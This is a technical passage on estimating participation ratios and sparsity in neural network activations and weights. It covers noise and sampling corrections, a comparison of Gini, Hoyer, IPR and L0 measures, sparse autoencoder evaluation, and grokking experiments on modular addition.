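Measuring each input twice can remove the bias from noise. Suppose a neuron's activation is s + n₁ on the first trial and s + n₂ on the second, where s is the signal and the two noise terms are independent with a mean of zero. On average, the square of either measurement is s² plus the noise variance, while the product of the two measurements is s². Chun and colleagues therefore rewrite their estimator so that its products combine activations from both trials. This requires only two trials, whereas averaging the measurements before computing PR takes many. The method does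 not remove noise that the two trials share, such as slow drift in the recording equipment, because n₁n₂ then does not average to zero.

An artificial network with its random components switched off gives the same activations whenever it receives the same input, so it has no trial noise. The way a researcher builds the table of activations can still add noise. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, describes an example from eight training runs of one small language model, three of which failed to converge. Each row of the table was one token's activation vector, averaged over a number of different contexts with the token at the same position. Averaging over a limited number of contexts leaves some error, which acts like noise of roughly equal variance in every direction.

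The noise also differed between runs. The variance of a token's activations across contexts varied by a factor of about 700 and was larger in better models. A higher PR in a better model could therefore have come from noisier averages.

To check this, Oskin split the contexts into two halves and built a table from each. If A and B are the two centered tables for n tokens, the cross-covariance is M = AᵀB/n. Errors that are independent between the halves cancel on average in M, just as n₁n₂ does. M is not exactly symmetric, so Oskin computed PR from the eigenvalues of (M + Mᵀ)/2. In every run, the result differed from the original PR by less than 1. The noise had varied enormously in relative terms but was always too weak to change PR much.

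Splitting the contexts does not correct for the number of tokens, because both halves contain the same tokens. Oskin notes that sampling makes the eigenvalues too uneven and lowers PR, most severely in the runs with the highest true PR. If the tokens are meant to represent the whole vocabulary, a researcher still has to leave out the pairs in which a token is paired with itself.

### Many tokens from a few texts

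A table of activation vectors with thousands of rows may contain far fewer independent samples. Tokens from the same text share a topic, a language and much of their context, so their vectors tend to be similar. If all the tokens in each text had the same vector, a thousand tokens from ten texts would amount to ten samples.

Partial similarity has a weaker version of the same effect. Suppose a researcher takes 100 tokens from each of ten texts, all with activation vectors of length 1, and the true PR is 100. The squared dot product of two tokens from different texts is then 1/100 on average. Say it is 1/10 for two different tokens from the same text. A token meets itself in 0.1 percent of the pairs, meets another token from its own text in 9.9 percent, and meets a token from another text in 90 percent, so

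1/PR_naive = 0.001 × 1 + 0.099 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.0199

The naive estimate is about 50, the same as from 100 independent tokens, even though the table has 1,000 rows.

The usual correction, which leaves out pairs of a token with itself, raises the estimate only to about 53, because most of the bias comes from pairs of different tokens in the same text. Leaving out all pairs from the same text gives 0.01, which corresponds to the correct PR of 100. The simplest solution is to take one token from each of many texts. Chun and colleagues did this with the last token of each sentence, but last tokens may have a different PR from tokens in general. Taking the token from a random position avoids that problem.

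### What to report

To judge a PR value, a reader needs to know P, Q, the number of separate texts, and how the tokens were chosen within them. Researchers should also report whether they centered the activations, and along which axis, since an uncentered offset or a dominant direction can distort the value at any sample size.

*Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) shows how to present an estimate from too little data. It counts the directions that hold 95 percent of the variance of a model's gradients, a measure that differs from PR but has similar sampling problems. The counts for three larger models were about 96, 100 and 107, based on only 200 text samples, compared with 2,000 for the smaller models. With so few samples, the 128 leading directions differed too much between two halves of the data. The paper therefore calls the counts "sample effective ranks" and does not interpret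 them as stable properties of the models.

A saturation curve shows how PR changes as the researcher adds inputs. Chun and colleagues report that researchers commonly judge by eye whether the curve has leveled off, and extrapolate informally if it has not. Based on the law, plotting 1/PR against 1/P should work better. If all neurons are present, the points should lie near a straight line that meets the vertical axis at 1/PR_true. For instance, naive PR estimates of 50 from 100 inputs and 66.7 from 200 give a line that meets the axis at 0.01, which corresponds to a PR of 100. The slope should be about 1. A steeper line suggests that the vectors have very unequal lengths, which makes the effective number of inputs smaller than P.

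A curve can level off at the wrong value. In the noise example above, it would level off at 31 instead of 10. If more tokens were drawn from the same ten texts, it would level off at about 53 instead of 100. The sample should therefore grow by whole texts, and noise needs a separate correction.

The report should also give an interval for PR, but the ordinary bootstrap does not work well for this. It draws P rows from the table with replacement, recomputes PR, and repeats this many times. Some rows appear more than once in each draw, and the extra pairs of identical vectors roughly double the 1/P term. With 100 inputs and a true PR of 100, the naive estimate is about 50, but the bootstrap values center on about 33.

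El Karoui and Purdom found that the bootstrap fails in similar ways for the largest eigenvalue. When the true eigenvalues were all equal and there were half as many dimensions as points, the bootstrap overestimated that eigenvalue's variance by a factor of up to 60. It worked well only when the largest eigenvalue was far above the rest.

Wang and Lopes avoid duplicate rows by generating new data. They estimate the true eigenvalues and how much the vectors vary in length, draw many artificial tables with those properties, and compute the statistic on each. They prove that this method's intervals for PR become accurate as the numbers of inputs and dimensions grow in proportion. The proof covers elliptical clouds, which are stretched spheres whose points may also vary somewhat in length. Activations that form separate clusters, or that include a few very long vectors, may not fit this description.

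New data from an artificial network is often easier to collect than to simulate. A researcher can draw ten separate sets of texts, compute the corrected PR on each, and report the average and the spread. To compare two checkpoints, the researcher should use the same ten sets for both and report the spread of the differences, because the checkpoints may share much of the random error. Either spread reflects the choice of texts but not the randomness of training, so a claim about how a kind of network usually develops also requires several training runs.

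## Comparison with Gini and other sparsity measures

A vector is sparse if a few of its components hold most of its total size. The inverse participation ratio (IPR) measures this, but papers on neural networks also use the Gini index, Hoyer's measure, Treves–Rolls sparseness, kurtosis and L0, the count of nonzero components. The same change can make a vector more sparse by one measure and less sparse by another. Most of these conflicts arise because the measures differ in whether they weight components by size or by squared size, and in whether they divide by the length of the vector.

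### Most of them are rescaled counts

Let c₁ to c_N be the sizes of a vector's components, without their signs. The participation number, 1/IPR, squares the sizes before converting them to shares of the total. Skipping that step gives another effective count:

M = (c₁ + … + c_N)² / (c₁² + … + c_N²)

The two counts agree when the nonzero components are equal. Otherwise M is higher, because squaring exaggerates the differences between them.

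Treves–Rolls sparseness, which comes from neuroscience, is M/N. Despite the name, a low value means a sparse vector. Hoyer's measure uses the square root of M and runs from 0 for an even vector to 1 for a single active component:

Hoyer = (√N − √M) / (√N − 1)

The Gini index comes from economics, where it measures inequality of income or wealth. To compute it, sort the components and convert them to shares of the total size, with p₁ the largest. The standard formula then rearranges to

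G = 1 − (1p₁ + 3p₂ + 5p₃ + …) / N

The sum in brackets is also an effective count, since it equals k when there are k equal components. It weights each share by its rank, so small components far down the list add more to it than they would by size alone.

Kurtosis is the average fourth power of a vector's components divided by the square of their average squared value, usually after subtracting the mean. If the mean is zero, kurtosis equals N × IPR, which is about 3 for a random Gaussian vector. If the mean isn't zero, subtracting it can give a sparse vector and a dense one the same kurtosis. For example, (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1, 0.1) both have a kurtosis of 3.25, because each has four equal components and one that differs. Without the subtraction, the values are 5 and 1.24.

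| Measure | Weights components by | Formula | Value for (1, 1, 1, 1, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | presence only | number of nonzero components | 5 |
| M | size | as above | 4.19 |
| Treves–Rolls | size | M / N | 0.84 |
| Hoyer | size | (√N − √M) / (√N − 1) | 0.15 |
| Gini | size and rank | as above | 0.18 |
| Participation number | squared size | 1 / IPR | 4.02 |
| Kurtosis, mean not subtracted | squared size | N × IPR | 1.24 |

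A long Gaussian random vector has a Gini index of about 0.41, a Hoyer value of about 0.20 and a Treves–Rolls value of about 0.64, so a Gini index of 0.4 is not evidence of structure.

Freedman and Mulligan (2025), in *Spontaneous Kolmogorov-Arnold Geometry in Shallow MLPs*, add to the confusion over names by calling √M the "participation ratio". They trained small networks with 32 hidden neurons and measured how every group of three neurons responds jointly to small changes in the three inputs, which gives 4,960 numbers. The average √M of these numbers fell from 27.3 before training to 16.2 after the network learned a product of sine waves. Squaring these averages gives approximately 740 effective groups before training and 260 after. When the network learned a linear function instead, √M stayed near its initial value, at 26.6.

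### Six criteria

*Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008) tests fifteen measures against six criteria. Four of the criteria come from the economist Hugh Dalton's work on inequality, so it helps to think of each component as one person's wealth. The table shows the results for four of the measures. The measure the paper calls kurtosis has the same formula as the IPR.

| Criterion | Change to the vector | Sparsity should | Measures that pass |
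|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | a larger component gives some of its size to a smaller one, without overtaking it on the way down | fall | Hoyer, Gini |
| Scaling | multiply everything by the same number | stay the same | L0, IPR, Hoyer, Gini |
| Rising Tide | add the same amount to every component | fall | IPR, Hoyer, Gini |
| Cloning | append a copy of the whole vector | stay the same | Gini |
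| Bill Gates | one component grows without limit | rise, once that component is large enough | IPR, Hoyer, Gini |
| Babies | append a zero | rise | L0, Hoyer, Gini |

Gini was the only one of the fifteen to pass all six, and Hurley and Rickard recommend it for that reason. But they did not test Treves–Rolls sparseness, which passes them all too. If the sizes have mean μ and variance s², then

M/N = 1 / (1 + s²/μ²)

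A Robin Hood transfer lowers the variance s² and leaves the mean μ unchanged, so M/N rises, which means less sparsity. Adding a positive constant to every component raises μ but not s², so M/N rises again. Multiplying every component by the same number or cloning the vector leaves s²/μ², and therefore M/N, unchanged. Hurley and Rickard prove that any measure that meets the Robin Hood, Scaling and Cloning criteria also meets the Bill Gates and Babies criteria, so Treves–Rolls meets those two as well.

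One entry in their results seems to be a mistake. They report that the ratio 1/√M fails Rising Tide, but they also prove that Hoyer's measure passes, and that measure depends only on M when the number of components is fixed. Their test case supports the proof. Adding 0.5 to each component of (1, 3, 5) raises M from 2.31 to 2.46, so the ratio falls, as Rising Tide requires.

### When Gini and the IPR point in opposite directions

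The IPR's failure to satisfy the Robin Hood criterion matters most for tracking training, because it affects comparisons between vectors of the same length. For example, making the two small components of (10, 1.5, 0.5) equal gives (10, 1, 1).

| Measure | (10, 1.5, 0.5) | (10, 1, 1) | Change in sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini | 0.528 | 0.500 | less sparse |
| M | 1.405 | 1.412 | less sparse |
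| Participation number | 1.050 | 1.040 | more sparse |

The total size is 12 in both cases, but the sum of squares falls from 102.5 to 102. This raises the large component's share of the squares from 97.6 to 98.0 percent, and the participation number falls. With three components, evening out the two smaller ones raises the IPR if they add up to less than the largest, and lowers it if they add up to more.

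With more components the disagreement can be large. Suppose one component is 10, fifty are 2 and fifty are zero. If each 2 is split evenly with a zero, all hundred small components become 1. The Gini index falls from 0.53 to 0.08, so by that measure the vector has become nearly even. But the participation number falls from 8.3 to 4.0, which suggests that the vector is twice as concentrated. The Gini index falls because the sizes became more equal, while the participation number falls because the large component's share of the sum of squares rose from a third to a half.

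The IPR would pass the criterion if the sum of the squared components were held fixed instead of the sum of their sizes. This is natural for a quantum wave, because its squared components are probabilities and must add up to 1. In a neural network, neither the sizes of the weights nor their squares have to add up to a constant, so the researcher has to choose which sum to hold fixed. If the IPR of a network's weights rises during training, it is worth checking whether the largest components grew or the small ones became more equal.

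### Added zeros and copies

The Cloning and Babies criteria concern vectors of different lengths. The table starts with the vector (3, 1), then appends either two zeros or a copy of the vector.

| Measure | (3, 1) | (3, 1, 0, 0) | (3, 1, 3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation number | 1.22 | 1.22 | 2.44 |
| Participation number / N | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| Treves–Rolls | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Hoyer | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.21 |
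| Gini | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.25 |

Like a count of nonzero components, the participation number stays the same when zeros are added and doubles when the vector is joined to a copy of itself. Dividing it by N makes it unchanged by copying and lower when zeros are added, so it then passes Hurley and Rickard's Cloning and Babies criteria. Their verdict on those two criteria therefore depends on this normalization. They concede that Cloning is open to argument, but defend it because they think a measure should converge as more components are drawn from the same distribution. The IPR also converges, but always to zero, because it shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

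Whether to divide by N depends on the purpose. If a researcher adds 1,000 silent neurons to a layer, the number of neurons that carry the signal stays the same, but the fraction falls. When N is fixed, as it usually is for checkpoints of one network, dividing by it does not affect the direction of change.

### Wide, sparse vectors and small noise

The Gini index is hard to interpret when nearly all components are zero. If k of N components are active and equal, the index is 1 − k/N. With 1,000 components, increasing the number of active ones from 10 to 20 lowers the Gini index only from 0.99 to 0.98, while the participation number doubles from 10 to 20. A network could therefore double the number of components it uses while its Gini curve looks flat.

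When Hurley and Rickard gradually replaced the ones in a test vector with zeros, the IPR hardly changed until the vector was very sparse, then rose sharply. In a vector of 1,000 equal components, setting half of them to zero raises the IPR only from 0.001 to 0.002, but raises the Gini index from 0 to 0.5.

Converting either score back to a count avoids both problems. For Gini, this count is N(1 − G). A logarithmic score, like the Rényi-based ones of Fernández and colleagues, is another option. For instance, 1 − log(k)/log(N) gives 0.67 when k = 10 of N = 1,000 components are active, and 0.57 when k = 20.

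Gini is also much more sensitive to small noise than the participation number. Suppose 10 components are 1 and the other 990 are 0.01 instead of zero. L0 jumps from 10 to 1,000, and the Gini index falls from 0.99 to 0.49. M rises from 10 to 39, but the participation number rises only from 10 to 10.2. Because of this jump in L0, Hurley and Rickard consider it useless with noisy data. The usual remedy is to count only components above a threshold, but then the result depends on the threshold.

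### Uses on trained networks

Nanda and colleagues used the Gini index in 2023 to track how sparse a small transformer's weights were across Fourier frequencies. Their network added numbers modulo 113, which gives 56 frequencies. In the trained network, the embedding matrix, which turns each input number into a vector, had substantial components at six frequencies, but later parts of the network used only five. If the components were equal, the Gini index would be 0.89 for six frequencies and 0.91 for five. Measuring the embedding's sparsity, by any measure, could not have shown which frequency was unused. Nanda and colleagues found which frequencies mattered by removing them from the network. Removing the five key frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing the rest improved it slightly.

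*Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues, 2024) uses a thresholded version of L0. It is the fraction of sine and cosine components that are more than half the size of the largest. For addition modulo 97, a low fraction went with successful learning. The fraction was a poor guide for multiplication, because networks that learned it used all frequencies about equally, so Furuta and colleagues instead measured whether each frequency was biased toward sine or cosine.

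Multiplication may still be sparse in another basis. Every nonzero number modulo 97 is a power of 5, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. A wave across the exponents would spread over the ordinary frequencies.

Like the IPR, all these measures depend on the basis. The Gini index of a single cosine is about 0.27 over 97 tokens but 0.98 over 49 combined frequencies. To test whether the neuron axes were special in their networks, Freedman and Mulligan rotated the axes at random many times and divided the largest response by its average after rotation. Training hardly changed this ratio for single neurons, but the ratio rose clearly for groups of two or three in the networks that had learned the product of sines, which indicates that those responses line up with particular neurons.

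The value also depends on what goes into the vector. *Simplicial Embeddings Improve Sample Efficiency in Actor-Critic Agents* (2025) stacks all activations into one vector, computes a single Gini index, and finds that agents with higher values tended to earn more reward. Stacking mixes inequality between the activations for one input with inequality between inputs. If one input gives the activations (1, 1) and another gives (9, 9), each vector has a Gini index of 0, but the stacked vector (1, 1, 9, 9) has one of 0.4. *Route-Induced Density and Stability (RIDE)* (2026) avoids this by computing Hoyer's measure for each token of a language model's input and then averaging.

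*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) uses the Gini index to summarize an experiment that swaps one part of a model's activations at a time and records the effect on the output. The paper treats values above 0.6 as good because they mean one part has far more effect than the others. For one set of results, the index was 0.46 for the raw effects, 0.22 after dividing each effect by the part's size, and 0.52 after dividing by the part's variance. A cutoff such as 0.6 is therefore meaningful only for a particular way of scaling the effects.

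### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers usually measure the sparsity of a sparse autoencoder by L0, the average number of latents (dictionary entries) active per token. L0 works better for latents than for ordinary activations because inactive latents are exactly zero.

Without sparsity, many rotated dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a preference for few active latents rules out most of them. But sparsity alone does not make latents meaningful. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly with a single active latent without teaching us anything.

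To score interpretability automatically, they have a language model write a description of each latent from examples that activate it. The model then uses the description to predict which other texts will activate the latent, and its accuracy is the score. They compared more than 200 autoencoders on this and seven other measures. A lower L0 often made latents easier to interpret, but a higher L0 gave better reconstruction and separated some related concepts better. They suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise.

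One problem with very sparse dictionaries is absorption. A latent for words that start with S might fire on 95 percent of them and miss the rest, because more specific latents cover those words. This means one fewer latent is active on those words, but it leaves an arbitrary gap. The automated score might well not reveal the gap, since the description would still predict most of the latent's activity.

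An experiment with known features shows more directly how a low L0 can mislead. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, generated artificial activations from 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. Autoencoders with an L0 of 11 recovered the features. At an L0 of 5, every latent blended several correlated features, and at an L0 of 18, some latents did. The training objective, rather than a failure of training, explains the blends at an L0 of 5, because they gave a lower reconstruction error (2.73) than a dictionary of the true features (4.88).

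Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had no list of true features for two small language models, so they tested how well a few latents could detect known concepts. Performance peaked at an L0 of around 200, whereas many public autoencoders have an L0 below 100. The peak is also higher than Karvonen and colleagues' compromise, probably because the two recommendations rest on different tests, and a latent that is easy to describe can still be a poor detector of the concept in its description.

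The link between L0 and interpretability also depends on how the autoencoder was trained. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) found that two standard types of autoencoder were less interpretable at an L0 of 128 than at 32, while one trained to work at every L0 up to 128 was almost equally interpretable at both. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) concludes that the combined L0 of several autoencoders is not a reliable guide to interpretability. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) argues that even a latent active on more than a tenth of tokens need not be a defect.

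Gini would be a worse guide than L0 when dictionaries differ in size, because unused latents raise it. With 50 equally active latents, Gini rises from 0.988 to 0.999 when the dictionary grows from 4,000 latents to 65,000. Karvonen and colleagues found that automated interpretability scores generally improved over that range, but absorption got worse for most types of autoencoder. In vision models, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of images that differ in exactly one attribute and found that larger dictionaries could make the latents match those changes less well.

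The clearest evidence for sparsity comes from models trained to be sparse. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) trained a transformer in which only the most active neurons in a layer can fire. Its neurons scored 0.866 on an automated test where guessing gives 0.5, compared with 0.667 for an ordinary transformer of the same width and 0.605 for one with the same loss. The gain therefore came from sparsity rather than extra width. Automated scores call for some caution, though, because *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports that most of their variation comes from choices in the scoring procedure.

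The L0 of an autoencoder is also limited as a way to detect hidden reorganization because the researcher often sets it. TopK autoencoders keep a fixed number of latents active, so their L0 would be the same at every checkpoint however the model changed. Other types penalize activity and let L0 vary. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial data, the L0 of one such type stayed near the true value over a wide range of penalties, so a change in it could be informative. However, nobody knows the true value for a language model, and a new autoencoder trained at each checkpoint may learn a different dictionary.

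### Which measure to use

The participation number is best for finding how many components hold most of a vector's squared length, particularly when there is small noise everywhere. M does the same for size instead of squared length, which gives the smaller components more weight. Gini and Treves–Rolls are both suitable for comparing how unequal the components are in vectors with different numbers of components, but Treves–Rolls shows changes in very sparse vectors more clearly because it doubles when the number of equal active components doubles. Hoyer's measure is a convenient score from 0 to 1 when the number of components is fixed.

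L0 is best for counting the active components in codes with exact zeros. Kurtosis is useful for comparing a set of weights with a bell curve, since a value well above 3 indicates a few unusually large weights if the mean is near zero. When looking for a change during training, reporting both the participation number and N(1 − G) helps show where the change occurred. If only N(1 − G) moves, the change is probably among the small components.

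## Grokking as a test with a known answer

Researchers can test participation measures on networks trained to do modular addition because they can identify the hidden change without those measures. They can look for the learned algorithm in the weights at any checkpoint and train comparison networks on data with no rule to learn. Training accuracy stays flat while the network switches from memorizing to calculating, but accuracy on new examples shows when the switch happened.

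### How cosines add numbers

The solution is easiest to follow in a network whose neurons square their inputs. In Gromov's version, each neuron has a frequency ω, which is a whole multiple of 2π/97. Its incoming weight is cos(ωa + φ) for the first number, a, and cos(ωb + ψ) for the second, b, where φ and ψ are random phases. The neuron adds the two weights and squares the sum, which produces the term

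2 cos(ωa + φ) cos(ωb + ψ) = cos(ω(a + b) + φ + ψ) + cos(ω(a − b) + φ − ψ)

Squaring has therefore turned separate waves in a and b into a wave in a + b. The neuron's outgoing weight for each possible answer q is cos(ωq + φ + ψ). Multiplying the wave in a + b by this weight gives

½ cos(ω(a + b − q)) + ½ cos(ω(a + b + q) + 2φ + 2ψ)

Only the term in a + b − q has no random phase, so it adds up across neurons, while the other terms nearly cancel in a wide network. If the neurons cover all 48 frequencies equally, the cosines of ω(a + b − q) sum to 48 for the correct answer and to −½ for each of the other 96 answers. With only one frequency, the runner-up would score 0.998 times as high as the correct answer.

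Gromov reports that training finds much the same solution as the hand-written weights. The trained weights are periodic, their phases approximately satisfy the required relation, and the networks reach perfect accuracy at smaller widths. He and colleagues tested the explanation by changing the activation function inside a trained network. The derivation relies on squaring, which treats positive and negative inputs alike. A network trained with ReLU kept 100 percent accuracy when they replaced ReLU with squaring or the absolute value. Accuracy fell to about 4 percent, roughly chance for the 23 possible answers, when they cubed the inputs or left them unchanged.

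### Periodic and memorizing neurons

Gromov measured progress toward this solution with the inverse participation ratio (IPR) of each neuron's weights in the Fourier basis, averaged over neurons. The average rose slowly from the start of training and faster during the transition to generalization. It kept rising quickly after test accuracy had reached 100 percent, which showed that the weights were still becoming more periodic when neither training nor test accuracy could rise further. It later leveled off below the exact solution's value because the trained weights still contained some noise.

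A rise that coincides with generalization does not show which neurons are responsible for the generalization. *To Grok or Not to Grok* (Doshi, Das and colleagues, 2023) investigated this by making networks memorize and generalize at once. The networks had 500 neurons and were trained on half of all sums modulo 97, with random answers for 35 percent of the training sums. Without weight decay, a network could reach nearly 100 percent accuracy on new sums and also reproduce the random answers. Its neurons fell into two groups, one with high IPRs and one with low.

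They then removed neurons one at a time. When they started with the lowest IPRs, the network gradually stopped reproducing the false answers but still got new sums right. Starting with the highest IPRs made it worse at new sums, though it still reproduced the false answers. This is the best evidence for the Fourier IPR, because they intervened on the network and found that a neuron's IPR predicted what the network would lose without it.

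Averaging over the network loses this information. If half of the neurons have an IPR of 0.46 and the other half have 0.02, the average is 0.24, the same as if every neuron had 0.24. Researchers should therefore plot the whole distribution.

Even the IPR distribution may not show a change in how much the network relies on each neuron. Doshi and colleagues also trained networks with batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's output by a learned factor. These networks could give correct answers even where the training data had false ones. They still had low-IPR neurons, and their IPR distribution looked much the same as without batch normalization, but they had learned smaller factors for those neurons. The IPR calculation first scales every weight vector to unit length, so these factors don't affect it. Weighting each neuron's IPR by the neuron's effect on the output would help show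 the change.

The IPR scale also varies between papers. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) gives the exact solution an IPR of 1, while Mehendale and Chopra give a single-frequency neuron ½. A final value of 0.45 is therefore less than half the maximum on the first scale but close to the maximum on the second. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* also confirms by experiment that networks trained on multiplication modulo 97 learn waves across the exponents.

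### Alarms in networks that never generalize

Mehendale and Chopra tested whether a rise in the Fourier IPR could be used to predict that a network was about to generalize. They trained two architectures on addition modulo 97. One was the 128-neuron multilayer perceptron (MLP) described earlier, trained on 35 percent of the sums for 100,000 steps with 15 random seeds. They also trained five MLPs on randomly shuffled answers, which a network can only memorize.

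The other architecture was a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons after its attention layer, trained on 30 percent of the sums for 25,000 steps. Of 30 runs with different seeds, 29 generalized. The remaining run and six additional runs with weaker weight decay memorized their training sums without generalizing, so they served as negative controls. The onset of grokking is the first recorded step at which accuracy on new sums reaches 95 percent.

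The alarm went off when the IPR rose more than three standard deviations above its average over an initial window. In the MLP, it went off before the onset in all 15 runs, but it also went off in all five networks with shuffled answers. It nearly always went off as soon as the window ended, so windows of 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 steps gave median warnings of 10,000, 7,500 and 2,500 steps. In the transformer, with either of the two shorter windows, it went off before the onset in all 14 generalizing runs tested, and it also went off in all seven controls.

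Memorization may make weights more periodic. He and colleagues found that all the frequencies in a neuron grew while their network was memorizing, but at different rates. This produced an impure version of the Fourier solution that fitted the training sums but failed on new ones. Unequal growth raises the IPR, which could explain the false alarms in the transformers, since they trained on correct sums. The reason for the false alarms with shuffled answers is less clear. An average over 128 neurons fluctuates little, so even a slight drift could exceed three standard deviations.

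The final level of the IPR may be more informative than an early rise, but no single threshold works for every network. The average final IPR ranged from 0.29 to 0.48 among Mehendale and Chopra's MLP variants in which every run generalized, depending on the loss, the activation function and the training settings. The Fourier IPR is therefore good evidence of where periodic weights are and which neurons use them, but a poor predictor of generalization.

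Other measures did little better. The effective rank and stable rank of the MLP's first weight matrix usually changed only after the onset. Of 63 combinations of measure, window and threshold, one, which used gradient size and a 5,000-step window, gave an early warning in every generalizing MLP without a false alarm. With a 2,500-step window, the same measure gave false alarms in all five controls. Mehendale and Chopra call this result exploratory because they tried so many combinations.

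### When the effective rank falls

Effective rank distinguished the transformers that generalized from those that did not, but only once the transition was under way. Mehendale and Chopra tracked the effective rank of the input matrix of the transformer's 512 neurons. The rank fell in two stages, and the first was unrelated to generalization. Weight decay multiplied every weight by 0.999 at each step, so by step 4,000 only about 2 percent of the initial random weights remained. Random weights spread over all directions, so losing them lowered the effective rank to about 60 percent of its starting value.

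They therefore measured compression from step 4,000 onward. The effective rank fell by another 60 percent on average in the 29 runs that generalized, and by 15 to 23 percent in the seven that did not. Its steepest fall came about 900 steps after the onset. The onsets ranged from step 6,500 to step 21,000, and the steepest fall tracked them closely. If compression resulted from memorization, it would have come at about the same step in every run, because every transformer had memorized its training sums by step 250. They found the same timing in 15 seeds that they trained only after choosing how to measure it.

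Six of the seven controls also differed from the main runs in weight decay, which complicates the comparison. With the weakest decay, about two thirds of the initial weights would remain at step 4,000, so part of the later fall in those runs probably came from the loss of random weights. In the only control with the same settings as the main runs, the fall was 15 percent.

Comparing runs at the same step avoids both problems. The table shows how many singular directions of the input matrix accounted for 99 percent of the sum of squared singular values, with the number of runs in brackets. All these runs had the same settings.

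| Step | Runs yet to reach their onset | Runs past their onset | Run that never generalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 77 (17) | 43 (12) | 84 |
| 12,500 | 72 (9) | 32 (20) | 86 |
| 15,000 | 67 (8) | 22 (21) | 81 |

This is strong evidence that the matrix becomes low-rank during the transition, rather than through long training or weight decay alone.

The fall would have given little warning. It began about 1,900 steps before the onset on average, when accuracy on new sums was already 34 percent. In 28 of the 29 runs, it began only after that accuracy had reached 10 percent. Someone who saw only the training curves would still have learned something from the fall, because training accuracy had been at its maximum since step 250.

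When the MLP was trained on the same task, its accuracy on new sums rose from 37 to 96 percent between steps 10,000 and 12,500, but the effective rank of its first weight matrix barely changed, going from 115.7 to 115.9. Like the transformer, the MLP learned periodic weights, but they covered most of the 48 frequencies, while the transformer's embedding matrix used about four. The same kind of algorithm can therefore form with or without a fall in rank.

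### Low rank does not bring grokking forward

A fall in rank during the transition could help the network generalize. To test this, Mehendale and Chopra limited the rank of a matrix from the start of training. They wrote the matrix as a product AB, where A has r columns and B has r rows, so its rank could not exceed r.

Writing a matrix as a product changes how it learns, even when r is too large to limit the rank. Each update depends on both factors, and weight decay on A and B acts as a penalty on the sum of the product's singular values. The control for each cap therefore used the same product form at full rank. Each row of the table covers five runs per matrix, and the average onset includes only runs that generalized.

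| Form of the matrix | Input matrix: generalized | Average onset | Embedding matrix: generalized | Average onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product, full rank | 5 of 5 | 14,100 | 5 of 5 | 18,050 |
| Product, rank up to 32 | 5 of 5 | 14,350 | 1 of 5 | 15,750 |
| Product, rank up to 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 |
| Product, rank up to 16 | 3 of 5 | 16,417 | 0 of 5 | none |
| Product, rank up to 8 | 1 of 5 | 12,500 | 0 of 5 | none |

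The transformer's final solution needs only about 13 directions of the input matrix and 8 of the embedding matrix, so most of these caps were high enough to allow it, but they still did not reliably help. Of the 20 runs with a capped embedding, 15 never generalized, and the five that did were on average slightly faster than the control. With only five runs per row, small differences are weak evidence, and a cap of 24 on the embedding oddly did better than a cap of 32.

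In the MLP, capping the rank at 32 slowed grokking by a factor of about 2.5, moving the onset from about step 1,700 in the control, which used the same product form at full rank, to about step 4,100. Without that control, the cap would appear to speed up grokking threefold, because the onset with an ordinary weight matrix came at about step 12,500. A penalty on the sum of the singular values also lowered the MLP's effective rank before the onset, and it delayed the onset from about step 12,700 to 16,200.

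Mehendale and Chopra conclude that compression is a signature of grokking, not its cause. The experiments are good evidence that low rank at the start doesn't help a network find the general solution. They are weaker evidence about compression partway through training, because the caps applied from the first step, when the network might need extra directions to find a solution. Removing the directions that support memorization could still help test accuracy rise once the new mechanism exists. Detection requires only a reliable signature, so whether compression causes grokking matters less for measurement than for explaining grokking.

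### Directions for accuracy and directions for outputs

Effective rank describes the singular values of a matrix but does not measure whether the network uses the corresponding directions. Mehendale and Chopra tested this by keeping only the k strongest singular directions of a matrix and leaving the rest of the network unchanged. Their accuracy count is the smallest k that keeps 99 percent of the network's test accuracy. Their output count is the smallest k that keeps the overall change in the network's output scores within 10 percent of their size.

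In the MLP, the accuracy count fell from about 110 near the onset to 65 at step 20,000 because the margin grew, not because the solution moved into fewer directions. The margin is the gap between the correct answer's score and the highest wrong score, and its median rose from 0.105 to 0.470 over this period. If deleting some directions narrows the gap by 0.2, an answer with a margin of 0.1 becomes wrong, while one with a margin of 0.5 stays right. The MLP could therefore lose more directions without giving a different answer, even though its scores still depended on them, and the output count stayed near 122.

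After step 20,000, the accuracy count and the effective rank moved in opposite directions.

| Measure of the MLP's first matrix | Step 11,000 | Step 20,000 | Step 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy count | 119 | 65 | 89 |
| Output count | 122 | 122 | 127 |
| Effective rank | 115.8 | 114.4 | 104.0 |

The effective rank fell because the strongest directions grew while the others stayed about the same size. The accuracy count rose because the neurons square their inputs. If t is the contribution of the strong directions to a neuron's input and r is that of the rest, deleting the rest changes the neuron's output by

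(t + r)² − t² = 2tr + r²

As t grows, deleting the same r does more damage, so the weaker directions matter more to the network while their share of the spectrum shrinks.

The MLP's high output count partly reflects its loss function, which trained it to give the correct answer a score of 1 and the others 0. This target contains every frequency equally, and leaving one out changes the scores by about 14 percent, which is over the standard's limit. MLPs trained with cross-entropy, which mainly rewards a high score for the correct answer relative to the others, ended with output counts of 70 to 81. But the count was still about 120 just after the onset and fell only later.

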